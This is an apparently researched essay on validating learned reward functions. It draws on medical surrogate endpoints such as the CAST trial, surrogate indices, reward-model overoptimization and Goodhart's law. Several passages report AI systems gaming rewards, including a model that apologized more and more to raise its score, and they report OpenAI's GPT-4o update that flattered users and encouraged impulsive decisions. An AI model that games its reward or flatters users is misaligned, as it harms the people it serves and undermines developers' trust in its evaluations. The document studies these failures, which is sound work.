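A low ratio may also have little to do with stable values. Requests within a theme range from innocent to clearly harmful. Someone who rates every request about children 80 and most others 20 has a ratio near zero for that theme, so she counts as very consistent. If she instead scored each request by how serious it is, her ratio might be near one, and the filter would tend to remove her. The more consistent half rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments tend to be lenient,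 but part of the gap could come from people who condemn whole topics. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that such filtering produces better reward models.

Even a better test of consistency would show only that an answer is stable. As Cronbach and Meehl point out, stability can count for or against a measure, depending on the theory. A hungry person should want a snack more before lunch than after it, so a measure of appetite that never changed would be suspect. The driver would give the same answer at different times, and however the questions were worded or ordered, for as long as she believed there were roadworks.

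Inconsistency is more useful as a warning about a particular answer than about the person who gave it. Someone who scores the same greeting 10 and then 100 has told researchers very little about greetings, but she may have firm views about cruelty. In the PluriHarms data, inconsistency varied more between themes than between people, and demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted it. This is a reason to give inconsistent answers less weight before discarding everything a person says.

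Ghafouri and colleagues also note that raters can be perfectly consistent and still answer different questions. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Researchers can find this out by interviewing raters or checking whether different groups treat the same items differently.

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, Wallach and others published a framework for AI evaluation in 2025 that separates a broad concept, the precise definition researchers choose for it, the instrument and the resulting measurements. Wallach and others criticize machine-learning researchers for confusing the choice of a definition with the choice of an instrument. A platform makes this mistake if it defines valuing learning as clicking on educational posts, because that leaves no way to test whether clicks measure it well. The platform could run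 that test if it defined valuing learning as wanting to understand something one will still remember next month.

### Anchoring value to one signal

Researchers can combine signals in one model instead of comparing them. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) did this for Twitter notifications in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, using three days of data. They treated whether a user values a notification as a hidden yes-or-no variable, and estimated the probability of a yes from what the user did with the notification, such as opening it, replying or watching a video.

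To connect these actions to value, they chose one signal, a click on "See less often", as an anchor and assumed that nobody clicks it on a notification she values. Suppose users click it on 6 percent of the notifications they have opened, and on 10 percent of the notifications they don't value, whether opened or not. Then users don't value 60 percent of the notifications they have opened, because 10 percent of 60 percent is 6 percent. The chance that a user values a notification she has opened is therefore 40 percent.

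But people may have to open a notification to discover that they dislike it. If they click "See less often" on 20 percent of the opened notifications they don't value, the same click data imply that only 30 percent of opened notifications lack value, and the chance that an opened one is valued rises to 70 percent.

Milli and colleagues met this problem in the Twitter data. Their model started from a 50 percent chance that a user values a notification. Opening the notification lowered that estimate to 44 percent when the model left out the link between opening and complaining, but raised it to 69 percent when the link was included. They had found that people complain more often after opening a notification, but that could also mean that people open the ones they value least. They sensibly rejected that reading because it seemed unreasonable, but this means their expectations about value helped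 them choose the model.

The method makes three assumptions about the anchor. First, whether a user values a notification must affect her chance of clicking "See less often", whatever else she has done. Second, that click must not influence her other actions, which is plausible because it usually comes last. Third, once she has clicked it, whether she opened the notification first must give no further information about whether she valued it. Milli and colleagues also assumed that users valued half of the notifications that Twitter's system chose and none of those it sent at random. They used the difference in behavior between the two groups to estimate how people act when they value a notification. They warn that this method is rough, since a system trained to attract clicks may get more of them for reasons other than users valuing what it sends.

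They explain that favorites would make a poor anchor because people also favorite a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation. "See less often" can mislead too. Someone may value news about a war but ask for less of it because she is tired. Another user may resent how easily notifications draw her into arguments but be too busy arguing to click the button. The model estimates a 93 percent chance that a notification has value if the user replied to it. On X, however, the posts that users replied to hardly matched their stated values. That is a different measure, but the contrast is a good reason to ask users about the notifications they reply to.

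Milli and colleagues recommend such surveys. They draw on a standard handbook of psychological testing, which lists five kinds of evidence for validity. Researchers can ask whether the available behaviors cover the whole construct, whether people act for the reasons the model assumes, whether the relations within the model make sense, whether the measure agrees with outside evidence such as surveys, and what happens when a platform uses the measure. The Twitter study tested only the relations within the model.

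## What does medicine's validation of surrogate endpoints teach?

A platform that ranks posts by a measure of value needs to know whether acting on that measure will make its users better off. Agreement among clicks, surveys and settings isn't enough to show that it will. Medical researchers have the same problem when they judge a treatment by a surrogate endpoint, an easily measured outcome, such as blood pressure, that stands in for the one that matters, such as death. Surrogates make trials shorter and cheaper, but a treatment can improve the surrogate while increasing the risk of death.

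### The CAST trial

People who have survived a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produce extra beats. Some drugs suppress these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they also prevent deaths. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers had recruited 2,309 patients by March 1989 and tried to suppress each patient's extra beats with one of three drugs. They succeeded with 1,727 patients, whom they then assigned at random to a drug or a placebo. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, gave these results over an average of ten months:

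| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Arrhythmia deaths and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from all causes | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on these drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 4.5), and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a later account, the researchers also stopped testing the third drug, moricizine, early because too many patients had died of heart problems in their first two weeks on it and a long-term benefit looked unlikely.

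The drugs did suppress the extra beats, since every patient in the comparison had responded to one of the drugs beforehand. Extra beats predict death, but it was wrong to conclude that a drug that removes them would prevent deaths.

Held-out choices and matching survey answers can likewise show, at best, that an inferred reward correlates with what people value, as extra heartbeats correlate with death. An AI system that acts on the reward relies on the stronger claim that raising it will give people more of what they value.

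### Prentice's criterion

In the year of the CAST report, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict standard for calling something a surrogate. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. Prentice requires that a test of whether Z affects S also be a valid test of whether Z affects T. For this, S must carry some information about T, and anyone who knows S must learn nothing more about T from knowing the treatment:

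P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

In other words, T is independent of Z given S. Prentice states the condition for the death rate at each point in time, with S as the patient's whole record up to then. In CAST, the condition would have required two patients with the same record of extra heartbeats to face the same risk of death, even if only one of them was taking the drug.

Treatments rarely meet this condition because they usually affect patients in more than one way. A cancer drug may shrink a tumor but also poison the patient, so two patients whose tumors have shrunk equally may face different risks. Prentice also discusses whether a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer could stand in for death in screening trials. The definition of "advanced" would have to meet two requirements that tend to conflict. It would have to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis had almost no risk of dying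 of the disease, and narrow enough that screened and unscreened women with the diagnosis had the same risk.

A surrogate may also work for some treatments but not others. Blood pressure might be good enough for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, as Prentice points out, but is unlikely to be useful for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

Researchers can test Prentice's condition if they have data on T as well as S. Some later criteria are harder to check because they concern how each patient would fare both with and without treatment, and nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*). *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) states that most criteria in the literature are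 not identifiable, some of them even with an unlimited number of randomized trials.

### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate that rises and falls with the true outcome, yet makes the true outcome worse. The same thing could happen with an inferred reward. Suppose an analyst fits a reward to the woman's lunches at the counter, based on the food, the price and the time she spends in line. An AI assistant then begins ordering for her and has lunch brought to her desk. Let S be the inferred reward, T what she values, and Z the assistant's new policy, with Z = 1 when the assistant orders and 0 when she does. Suppose also that

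T = 2S − 3Z.

| Lunch | S | T |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lunch at the counter | 4 | 8 |
| Better lunch at the counter | 5 | 10 |
| Ordinary lunch from the assistant | 5 | 7 |

At the counter, every extra point of inferred reward comes with two extra points of what she values. The assistant raises S by 1 by sparing her the wait in line. That is worth 2 points to her, but she also loses 3 under the new arrangement, so T falls by 1. The lost 3 points might be the value of eating with her colleagues. She ate with them at every lunch in the record, so the analyst could not learn what their company was worth to her.

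This breaks Prentice's condition, since lunches with the same inferred reward of 5 are worth 10 at the counter and 7 at her desk. But predicting more lunches at the counter would never expose the problem, because Z was 0 at all of them. Comparing the assistant's lunches with one another wouldn't either, since S and T rise together among those too.

The paradox can also arise when something else influences both S and T. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individual Treatment Regimes* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a treatment raises S by 1 and lowers T by 1, while a trait that half the population has raises both by some amount α. If α is 10, the paper's formula gives a correlation of 0.94 between S and T, even though the treatment moves them in opposite directions. Free time may be such a trait on social media, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham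 and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. People with more free time tend to use an app more this week and are more likely to be using it months later. A change that gets everyone to use the app more this week doesn't give them more free time, so it may not make them more likely to be using it months later.

Even a surrogate that always moves in the right direction can lead to bad decisions when there isn't enough of a treatment for everyone. In another example from Xu and colleagues, with numbers chosen here for illustration, a treatment raises a person's surrogate by 2 + X and her true outcome by 2 − X, where X is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Everyone benefits, but if only half of the people can have the treatment, choosing those with the largest gains in the surrogate yields an average true gain of 1.25. Choosing at random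 yields 1.5, and the best choice yields 1.75. An AI system with limited time to spend on a person's affairs faces the same kind of choice, so it needs a reward that ranks possible actions correctly, not just one that shows each would do some good.

### Comparing effects across trials

Prentice's condition concerns individual patients within a trial. In 2000, Marc Buyse and colleagues set out a way to validate surrogates by comparing whole trials. Each trial provides estimates of the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the true outcome. With enough trials, researchers can see whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the true outcome. They measure this with R², the share of the variation in effects on the true outcome that the effects on the surrogate explain. An R² of 1 would let them predict a new treatment's effect on the true outcome exactly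 from its effect on the surrogate, provided the treatment resembled the ones already tested.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper on software that uses language models, proves that a surrogate can meet Prentice's condition in every trial and still be useless for predicting effects across trials. Suppose every treatment affects T only through S, but a one-point rise in S raises T by a point in half of the trials and lowers it by a point in the other half. We then couldn't tell whether a new treatment helps from knowing that it raises S. Conversely, if each treatment adds the same amount to S as to T, but the two are otherwise unrelated, the effect on S predicts the effect on T perfectly even though Prentice's condition fails. So accurate prediction of individual choices is no substitute for evidence about what happens when an AI system's policy changes.

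Tomasz Burzykowski and Buyse later proposed the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit with a chosen level of confidence. Schultzberg adapts it for a company with a customer-support chatbot. Before launching a change, the company scores a sample of the chatbot's replies on whether they resolve the customer's problem. After launch, it can see how many customers neither need a human nor come back within a week. In his example, the effects of changes have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points on the test score and 0.3 points on the live outcome, and R² is 0.6.

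Suppose a change improves the test score by 2.94 points. The model predicts a live gain of only 0.28 points, with a standard deviation of 0.22, which leaves a 10 percent chance that the change has no benefit or does harm. If the company accepts that risk, its threshold is 2.94 points. It could launch 14 percent of changes on the test score alone and drop another 6 percent, but would still need live experiments for the other 80 percent. If R² were 0.3, the same formula would raise the threshold to 4.84 points.

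These figures assume that the effects follow bell curves and that the company knows how they are related. In practice, the company has to estimate that relation from noisy experiments, which make it look weaker. With realistic noise in this example, a true R² of 0.6 would appear as 0.24. Schultzberg corrects for the noise by subtracting its known amount before calculating R².

### Surrogates for long-term outcomes

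Online companies use surrogates because they usually test a change for days or weeks but want to know how it will affect customers over months or years. One common approach is the surrogate index, which Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed in 2019. The company uses data on past customers to build a model that predicts the long-term outcome from many short-term measures and each person's background. It then runs a short experiment, predicts each participant's long-term outcome, and estimates the long-term effect as the difference between the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups.

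*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this method. Treatment must be as good as randomly assigned, the short-term measures and background must satisfy Prentice's condition, and they must predict the outcome for people in the experiment just as they did for past customers. Adding short-term measures makes an effect less likely to bypass all of them. But it doesn't remove the problem of unobserved traits, such as free time, that influence both short-term and long-term behavior, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out.

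The method has worked well in some tests. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes an experiment in which, after the first month, effects estimated from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. A policy chosen to maximize revenue over one to six months was not detectably better than the existing policy. But Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, the music service, in which several methods based on observational data often gave biased estimates of long-term effects and sometimes got the direction wrong.

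Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, tested whether a simple surrogate index based on the first 14 days would lead to the same conclusions as measuring the outcome for 63 days. The A/B tests, which randomly gave users different versions of the product, compared 1,098 new versions of Netflix's personalization algorithms with existing ones. The index led to the same conclusion about 95 percent of the time. Of the versions it would have launched, 79 percent also showed a significant benefit at 63 days. It would have launched 65 percent of the versions that showed such a benefit, and none that turned out to be significantly harmful.

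The 95 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting no statistically significant effect at 63 days would have been right for about 79 percent of the versions. The paper also reports that about 86.5 percent of the index's results were not significant. If the 79 and 86.5 percent figures are both right, the index and the 63-day results agreed on at most 92.5 percent of the versions, which is below the reported 95.

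The outcome was also easier to predict because the surrogate was an early measurement of the same quantity. The outcome was an average over 63 days, including the first 14. The study therefore supports using two weeks of a metric to predict two months of it, but it doesn't test whether the metric reflects what members value.

### When the short run misleads

Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop where experts mostly agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions. Most of these experts work for platforms, but they have seen many more experiments than outsiders have. There is little published evidence, partly because companies seldom run long experiments. Companies also tend to end obviously bad changes early, so they have less evidence about how well surrogates predict harm than about how well they predict benefit.

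The known reversals often involve the quality of content. Facebook turned off some of the filters that limited low-quality posts for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts and other items, but after two years they were less active. The filters against clickbait and pages built to show advertisements made the most difference. In another experiment, Facebook sent some users only the more relevant notifications. They spent less time on the site than the comparison group at first, but more after a year. In both cases, short-run activity was misleading even about long-run activity, so it would be risky to treat it as a guide to what users value.

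Schultzberg tested a different surrogate, a language model's rating of how clearly a headline told readers what they would get. He used experiments from the website Upworthy in which visitors saw different headlines for the same article. For 183 pairs of headlines, he compared the change in rating with the change in clicks. Although both were measured fairly precisely, the ratings explained only 2.3 percent of the variation in the effects on clicks after correction for noise. The surrogate threshold effect was 134 points on a scale that allows a change of at most 100, so the method would require a live test of every new headline.

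This result shows that the method can recognize a useless surrogate, but the surrogate's failure isn't surprising. A headline may attract clicks because it doesn't say what the article contains, and Schultzberg acknowledges that the ratings and the clicks measure different things. Trial-level validation also assumes that the true outcome was chosen well. If readers value knowing what they will get, clarity might be closer to what they value than clicks are. The analysis would still count clarity as a poor surrogate, because it uses clicks as the true outcome.

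### Where the analogy breaks down

CAST could overturn a plausible surrogate because everyone agreed that deaths mattered and the researchers could count them. There is no such endpoint for what people value, as attempts to validate psychological tests without a gold standard showed. The nearest substitute might be a person's judgment after she has lived with a policy for a month and knows the relevant facts. An R² calculated with that judgment as T would show how well the inferred reward predicts effects on the judgment. It would show how well the reward predicts effects on what she values only to the extent that her judgment reflects those values accurately.

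A false belief that influences both the inferred reward and the judgment could produce a high R², just as it can make several measures agree. If drivers wrongly believe there are roadworks on the highway, a navigation app that sends them along the river more often will raise both the inferred reward and their reported satisfaction. To discover the mistake, researchers would have to include an intervention that tells some drivers there are no roadworks.

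A system that optimizes an inferred reward also searches for ways to raise it, which a drug doesn't do with a biomarker. People can make a surrogate unreliable in the same way. One participant in the workshop described a company that finds that engagement on day 7 of an experiment predicts engagement on day 60. If a team then sends users a notification every seven days, day 7 engagement will rise, but for a reason that may be unrelated to why it predicted day 60 engagement.

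How accurately researchers measure the surrogate can also differ between policies. Schultzberg considers a language model that judges a chatbot's replies and correctly labels 90 percent of the good ones from the old version but only 87 percent of those from the new one. In his example, this turns a real improvement of 2 percentage points into an apparent loss of 0.25 percentage points. Scoring more replies would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error. The same error could occur with a reward model if a new policy produced good answers in a style the reward model had learned to score lower.

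### Validating one class of policy at a time

Medicine's most useful lesson for inferred rewards is to test them by intervention, separately for each class of intervention. Sigerson and colleagues report general agreement that surrogate indices work well only among experiments of the same class. An index learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading when applied to a change in ranking. Netflix took the same precaution with a later metric. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that the company based the metric on 123 past tests, chosen for their similarity to the tests it would inform.

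Researchers need to define the classes before they look at the results. Schultzberg constructs two classes of change. Within each class, the surrogate explains none of the variation in the true outcome, but when the classes are combined, R² is 0.81. This can happen if changes in one class tend to do well on both measures and changes in the other tend to do badly on both. The combined R² then reflects the difference between the classes, and the surrogate doesn't help anyone choose between changes in the same class.

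Evidence against a surrogate or a treatment has limits too. According to CAST's preliminary report, nobody knew whether the trial's results applied to other patients. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that treatment guidelines still extended the warning, without relevant data, to related drugs and to people with other heart conditions.

To validate an inferred reward, a developer could randomly assign people to different versions of an AI system's policy and measure how each version changes both the inferred reward and the best available evidence of what those people value. Doing this for many versions would give an R² and a threshold for that class of policy. The result would apply to a new version only if it resembled the old ones. That is reasonable to assume for another small change to how an assistant words its suggestions, but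 much harder to defend when the assistant gains the power to spend its user's money, because no earlier version could affect the user in that way.

Testing would also have to continue after launch. If a company stops measuring the true outcome whenever the surrogate looks good enough, it won't notice if the surrogate later stops predicting it. Schultzberg recommends still running live experiments on a random share of the changes that the rule would have approved without testing.

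All this takes many experiments. In Schultzberg's simulations, a company tried to ensure that fewer than 5 percent of the changes it launched did no good. With records of 100 past changes, it ended up with a rule that broke this limit 20 percent of the time. With 400, it did so 6 percent of the time. Schultzberg assumed in these simulations that his statistical model was correct. Sigerson and colleagues report that many platforms have too few relevant long-run experiments even to build a surrogate index from experiments alone. A developer of a general-purpose assistant would need a separate set of experiments for each class of things the assistant is allowed to do.

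## Does a good fit to behavior say what happens when the reward is optimized?

Experiments like these measure policies that a developer has already thought of. An AI system that optimizes an inferred reward looks for new ones, and it will choose whatever scores highest, even if people have hardly ever done it. Even if the woman at the lunch counter has a true reward and the analyst has modeled her planner correctly, a close fit means only that the inferred reward is nearly right on average for the kinds of choices in the data, apart from the ordinary ambiguity of scale and zero point. It can still be badly wrong about the option that the system picks.

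### One bad dish

Suppose an assistant can order lunch from any kitchen in town. It has records of 10,000 lunches eaten by people who share the woman's tastes exactly, each with an honest rating from 0 to 1. The reward function fitted to these ratings is exactly right about every dish except the oysters, which appear in the records only once because the restaurant that sells them had just opened. Their true reward is 0, but the fitted function gives them 1. The best other dish has a true reward of 0.9.

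The average error is 1/10,000 × 1, or 0.0001. A test on 1,000 new lunches would probably measure an error of zero, since there is a 90 percent chance that none of them would include oysters. But an assistant that maximizes the fitted reward will order oysters every day. The woman gets 0 when she could have had 0.9, so the regret is 0.9, which is 9,000 times the average error.

The oysters are rare in the data because people rarely had the chance to order them. If people had turned the oysters down 9,999 times, a softmax model would have implied that people disliked them.

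An analyst can guarantee low regret if the data cover every action well enough. Let D(a) be the share of the data in which action a appears, and suppose that it is at least d for every action. Let e(a) be the size of the error in the learned reward for a, so that the average error ε is the sum of D(a)·e(a). If a\* is the best action and â is the one with the highest learned reward, then

regret = R(a\*) − R(â) ≤ e(a\*) + e(â) ≤ ε/d.

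The first inequality holds because the learned reward ranks â at least as high as a\*. If a\* is really better, the learned reward must undervalue a\*, overvalue â, or both. The second inequality holds because a\* and â each make up at least a fraction d of the data, so their errors contribute at least d·(e(a\*) + e(â)) to the average.

In the lunch example, ε and d are both 0.0001, so the guarantee is only that regret is at most 1, which is always true on a scale from 0 to 1. A guarantee of 0.1 would need an average error of 0.00001. The problem gets much worse with more actions, because d can be at most one divided by the number of actions. A chatbot that writes just 20 words, choosing each from a list of 1,000, has 10⁶⁰ possible answers. Guaranteeing a regret of 0.1 would then need an average error below 10⁻⁶¹, which is too small for any test to measure.

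### Guarantees for longer tasks

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove similar results for tasks with many steps. In Fluri's summary on LessWrong, a data distribution is safe if every reward model with an average error below ε leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit. Any distribution that gives every action in every state a nonzero probability is safe for a small enough ε. The allowable error is proportional to the probability of the rarest combination of state and action, as in the one-step case. The researchers also show that this bound cannot be improved by more than a factor of √2.

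A developer usually has to accept whatever error ε training can achieve. For a fixed ε, a data distribution is unsafe if some policy with high regret uses only states and actions that together make up less than ε of the data, because the reward model can greatly overestimate that policy's reward while being right about everything else. If there are at least 1/ε such policies with no states or actions in common, no distribution is safe, because the data can't cover all of them well enough. With ε at 0.0001, that would take 10,000 separate ways of behaving badly. Fluri argues that chatbots could easily have that many. A chatbot can explain how to build a bomb in many languages and styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of these will be very rare in the training data.

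Developers often try to prevent such failures with a penalty on moving away from known behavior, which they measure by KL divergence. If π₀ is the known behavior, R̂ the learned reward and λ the weight of the penalty, the best policy under the penalty is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a)·exp(R̂(a)/λ).

Suppose 98.99 percent of the recorded lunches were ordinary dishes with a reward of 0.5, 1 percent were the best dish, and 0.01 percent were oysters. The table shows what the assistant would order as the penalty gets weaker.

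| Penalty weight λ | Best dish | Oysters | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 1% | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 1% | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 90% | 7% | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 40% | 60% | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The reward function is the same in every row. Optimizing it improves the woman's lunches when the penalty is strong but ruins them when the penalty is weak. The learned reward rises with each row down the table.

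Fluri and colleagues prove that a penalty of this kind provides some protection. If the known behavior is not already the best under the penalty, and the reward model's error is small enough, the new policy will be better than the known behavior. But for a fixed error, the guarantee still fails when the data contain too little of the behavior of some very bad policy. They prove a similar result for the method used to train chatbots.

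This happens because, as an action becomes rarer, the penalty for choosing it grows much more slowly than the error that can go unnoticed. Suppose oysters appeared in only one of every hundred million lunches. At a λ of 0.05, a learned reward of 1.59 would make the assistant order them as often as the best dish. The average error would then be less than 0.00000002, far lower than before. Capping the learned reward at 1 would prevent this failure, but only an analyst who knows the true maximum can set such a cap.

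These are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model fits it, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri says that deep learning often does better than the worst case and calls the results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use, which seems fair.

### Values that the reward leaves out

A reward function can also leave out something people value. In the surrogate paradox, the reward function left out the company of the woman's colleagues at lunch.

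Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when a system keeps optimizing a reward that includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person values. In their model, more of any attribute is better, but limited resources force the system to trade one against another. They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute the reward leaves out will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could lower that attribute further and use the resources to raise one that the reward includes.

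Their example is a social media feed whose four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. The feed's value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the feed starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18, and the company optimizes only revenue and engagement. The total can rise to 20 when all four attributes reach 5. But the company's reward is highest when revenue and engagement are each 7.07 and diversity and well-being are zero, which brings the total down to 14.1.

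Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss has no limit under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than any given level. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. This is likely when each further gain in an attribute adds less value or takes more resources than the last. The result applies to a system that optimizes one fixed reward forever and has the power to trade away what people care about. An assistant that only orders lunch has little of that power, but one that runs a company might have a lot.

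A different mistake is to include in the reward function something that people want only because it leads to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a means can lead a system to abandon the end. Suppose that dinner with friends is worth 20 points to the woman, and that each dinner takes 40 days to arrange. She books a table only so that the dinner can happen, but the fitted reward adds one point for every day on which she has a booking. An assistant could earn a point a day by postponing the dinner forever, but only about half a point a day, plus a little for the booking, by letting it happen. An assistant that optimized the fitted reward would therefore never let her have the dinner, even though that reward is wrong by only one point on each day she has a booking.

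### Learned rewards under pressure

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of these pairs, then optimized each smaller model's score and measured how the gold score changed.

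They optimized in two ways. One was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas describe the change in the gold score:

best-of-n: d·(α − β·d)

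reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·log d).

The values of α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it accurately predicted results for n up to 60,000.

Random noise in the learned reward can't easily explain the fall. If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward, the true reward would still rise, but half as fast as the learned reward. A fall means that the errors are worse than that among the highest-scoring answers, as they are for the oysters.

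The study also provides some support for judging reward models by held-out prediction. Reward models trained on more data did better under optimization, and the researchers found weak evidence that models with equal held-out error were about equally robust, whatever their size. So a developer choosing between two reward models has reason to prefer the one that predicts better, but can't determine from the error alone how far it is safe to optimize. *CriticHack* (2026), which studies rewards that robots learn from images, also notes that a reward model's accuracy in ranking fixed examples is an imperfect guide to behavior after optimization.

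*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model's score rose when it apologized, so it apologized more and more until training collapsed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists repetitive, long-winded and stylistically exaggerated answers among the usual results of this kind of optimization.

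Another way to test a learned reward is to train a new agent on it from scratch. Researchers often judge a reward by the agent that trained alongside it, but McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) show in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that this can be misleading. They simulated the raters with a known reward and the same softmax rule that their method assumed, so the planner was correct. They then varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons in a task where a simulated animal learns to run. With more training, the original agent ran better, but new agents trained on the finished reward ran worse.

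McKinney and colleagues suggest that the better-trained agent mostly supplied examples of good running, so the reward model learned little about the clumsy movements a new agent starts with. In this case, data from more successful behavior made the reward less useful. They didn't find this pattern in their simpler environments, and they warn that larger tasks may fail for other reasons.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports better results for rewards that researchers had corrected with feedback. New agents trained on these rewards did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose management and pandemic response. But the glucose agent got worse when researchers trained it for much longer than they had trained agents while correcting the reward. The paper recommends training new agents for the same length of time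 as during correction, so the reward has been shown to work only for that amount of optimization.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

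Before the release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior felt "slightly off", though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went by the users' response and finished the release on April 25. Within two days it was clear something was wrong, and on April 28 the company began restoring the earlier version.

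The test with users was not fully independent of the training. OpenAI says that such tests look at thumbs ratings, direct comparisons and patterns of use. An update trained partly on thumbs ratings should get good thumbs ratings, so that part of the test could show only that the training had worked. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

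This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and it includes no measurements. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it didn't report testing each change separately for its effect on flattery, so we can't tell how much the thumbs signal contributed. The episode does show that a company with hundreds of millions of users can release a harmful update after good results on most of its tests. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release because of testers' concerns even when the numbers look good.

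### What the defenses cost

The simplest defense is to stop optimizing before the true reward starts to fall. In the lunch table, stopping at a λ of 0.05 gives an average true reward of 0.83, close to the maximum of 0.9. But an analyst who sees only the learned reward doesn't know where to stop. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had the gold model. A developer would need new evidence at each stage about what people value. The abstract of an ICML talk, *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, likewise recommends asking whether each improvement in a surrogate still brings a matching improvement in the target.

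For very capable systems, stopping early would mean giving up much of what makes them attractive. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyze systems that optimize a fixed reward for outcomes, such as curing cancer by any means that works. They contrast a humanoid robot that moves at random, and so falls over and lies there harmlessly, with a superintelligent one that maximizes a random reward and might rearrange the world beyond recognition. They prove that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. However, designers want to reward outcomes so that a system can find strategies people don't know,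 and limiting its capability rules some of those out.

Staying close to known behavior limits how much the true reward can increase, and researchers can partly calculate that limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider answers whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If K is the limit on KL divergence, the average gain can't exceed σ√(2K), however good the reward model is. Doubling the possible gain therefore takes four times the divergence. Choosing the best of 16 answers can gain at most 1.9 standard deviations, and choosing the best of 8,192 at most 4. The formula for the penalized policy also gives zero probability to any action that has zero probability under known behavior, so the assistant will never discover the woman's ideal lunch if nobody has ever ordered it.

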